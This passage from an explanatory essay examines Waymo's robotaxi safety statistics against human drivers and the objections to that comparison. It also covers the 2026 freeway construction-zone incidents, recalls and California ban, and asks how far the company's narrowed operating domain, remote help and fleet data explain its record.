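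The improvement varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. This may be partly because careful driving can't always prevent a car from being hit from behind.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The 271 million miles almost equal the RAND figure, but at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. Instead, Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Their system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.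 These tests show that the system avoids many human mistakes, but they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

### Objections to the comparison

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The five cities in the comparison also have little snow. The figures show that Waymo's cars are safer than people where Waymo operates, but not that they would be safer on a snowy mountain road.

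The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers or with taxi drivers, because nobody publishes data on how far those people drive. Even if careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, 29 would be expected, and Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people, and found that Waymo's had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

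Waymo produced some of these studies, alone or with the insurer Swiss Re. But US law requires the company to report crashes to the federal safety regulator, and outsiders can check its results against the public reports. A greater weakness is that the figures combine many software versions, so an update could make the cars worse in some rare situation long before the overall average changed.

### Trouble on the freeway

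Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) describes how freeways have been the hard part of driving for Waymo. The industry used to expect them to be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across traffic. In May 2026, Waymo stopped its freeway service after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Freeway rides resumed in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

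The problem soon came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car drove onto the shoulder, trying to pass police slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it from 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. By the end of November, it still had no other remedy for closed lanes.

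Nobody reported a collision or injury in the closed lanes, so these incidents would not appear in the crash figures even if those figures included freeways. They still matter because a car that repeatedly enters construction zones without hitting anyone may hit a worker the next time. The repeated failures also fit the long-tail argument, since cones, lorries and patrol cars can close a lane in countless arrangements, and a fix for some may not work for others.

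Other failures are harder to attribute to rarity. School buses with flashing red lights are common, yet Waymo's cars kept passing stopped ones, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it. Federal investigators are examining why, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. In another recall, Waymo changed how its cars respond to hand signals after one followed a police officer's directions and then collided with something when the officer was briefly hidden from view.

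### How Waymo made the tail manageable

Waymo's record refutes the strong form of the long-tail argument, that rare cases would keep any learning system from driving more safely than people. Waymo achieved this record both by training its model and by reducing what the model had to handle.

Waymo did so partly by choosing where to drive. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company starts on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads. Waymo expands its service area as confidence grows. In October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). When a kind of road proves too difficult, the company can withdraw, as it did from freeways.

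A Waymo car in an uncommon situation can also request information from a remote worker. In 2020, Casado and Bornstein recommended both narrowing the problem and handing exceptional cases to people. But remote help depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and a car that keeps driving along a closed lane may have failed to do so.

Waymo equates its fleet's 271 million miles to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving. An event that a person meets once in a lifetime has therefore happened to the fleet about 300 times, and a lesson from one car can reach all the others in the next update. No human driver learns from so much experience, so the fleet's success doesn't show that the system needs less data than a person.

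Compute contributed to all of this through training, simulation and the search through recordings. The scaling study suggests that larger models would drive better still. But the study's largest training runs used hundreds or thousands of times less compute than Chinchilla's, and its best models needed far more data for their size than language models do. Waymo hasn't published a comparison that separates the effect of compute from the effects of mapping, remote help and fleet data, so nobody can credit the safety record to compute alone.

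Few other uncertain domains offer all these advantages. A robotaxi company encounters many of its rare cases every week, usually finds out within seconds whether its car handled them, and can refuse a trip that looks too hard. A finance ministry may see only one banking crisis in a generation, and it can't decline to deal with it.
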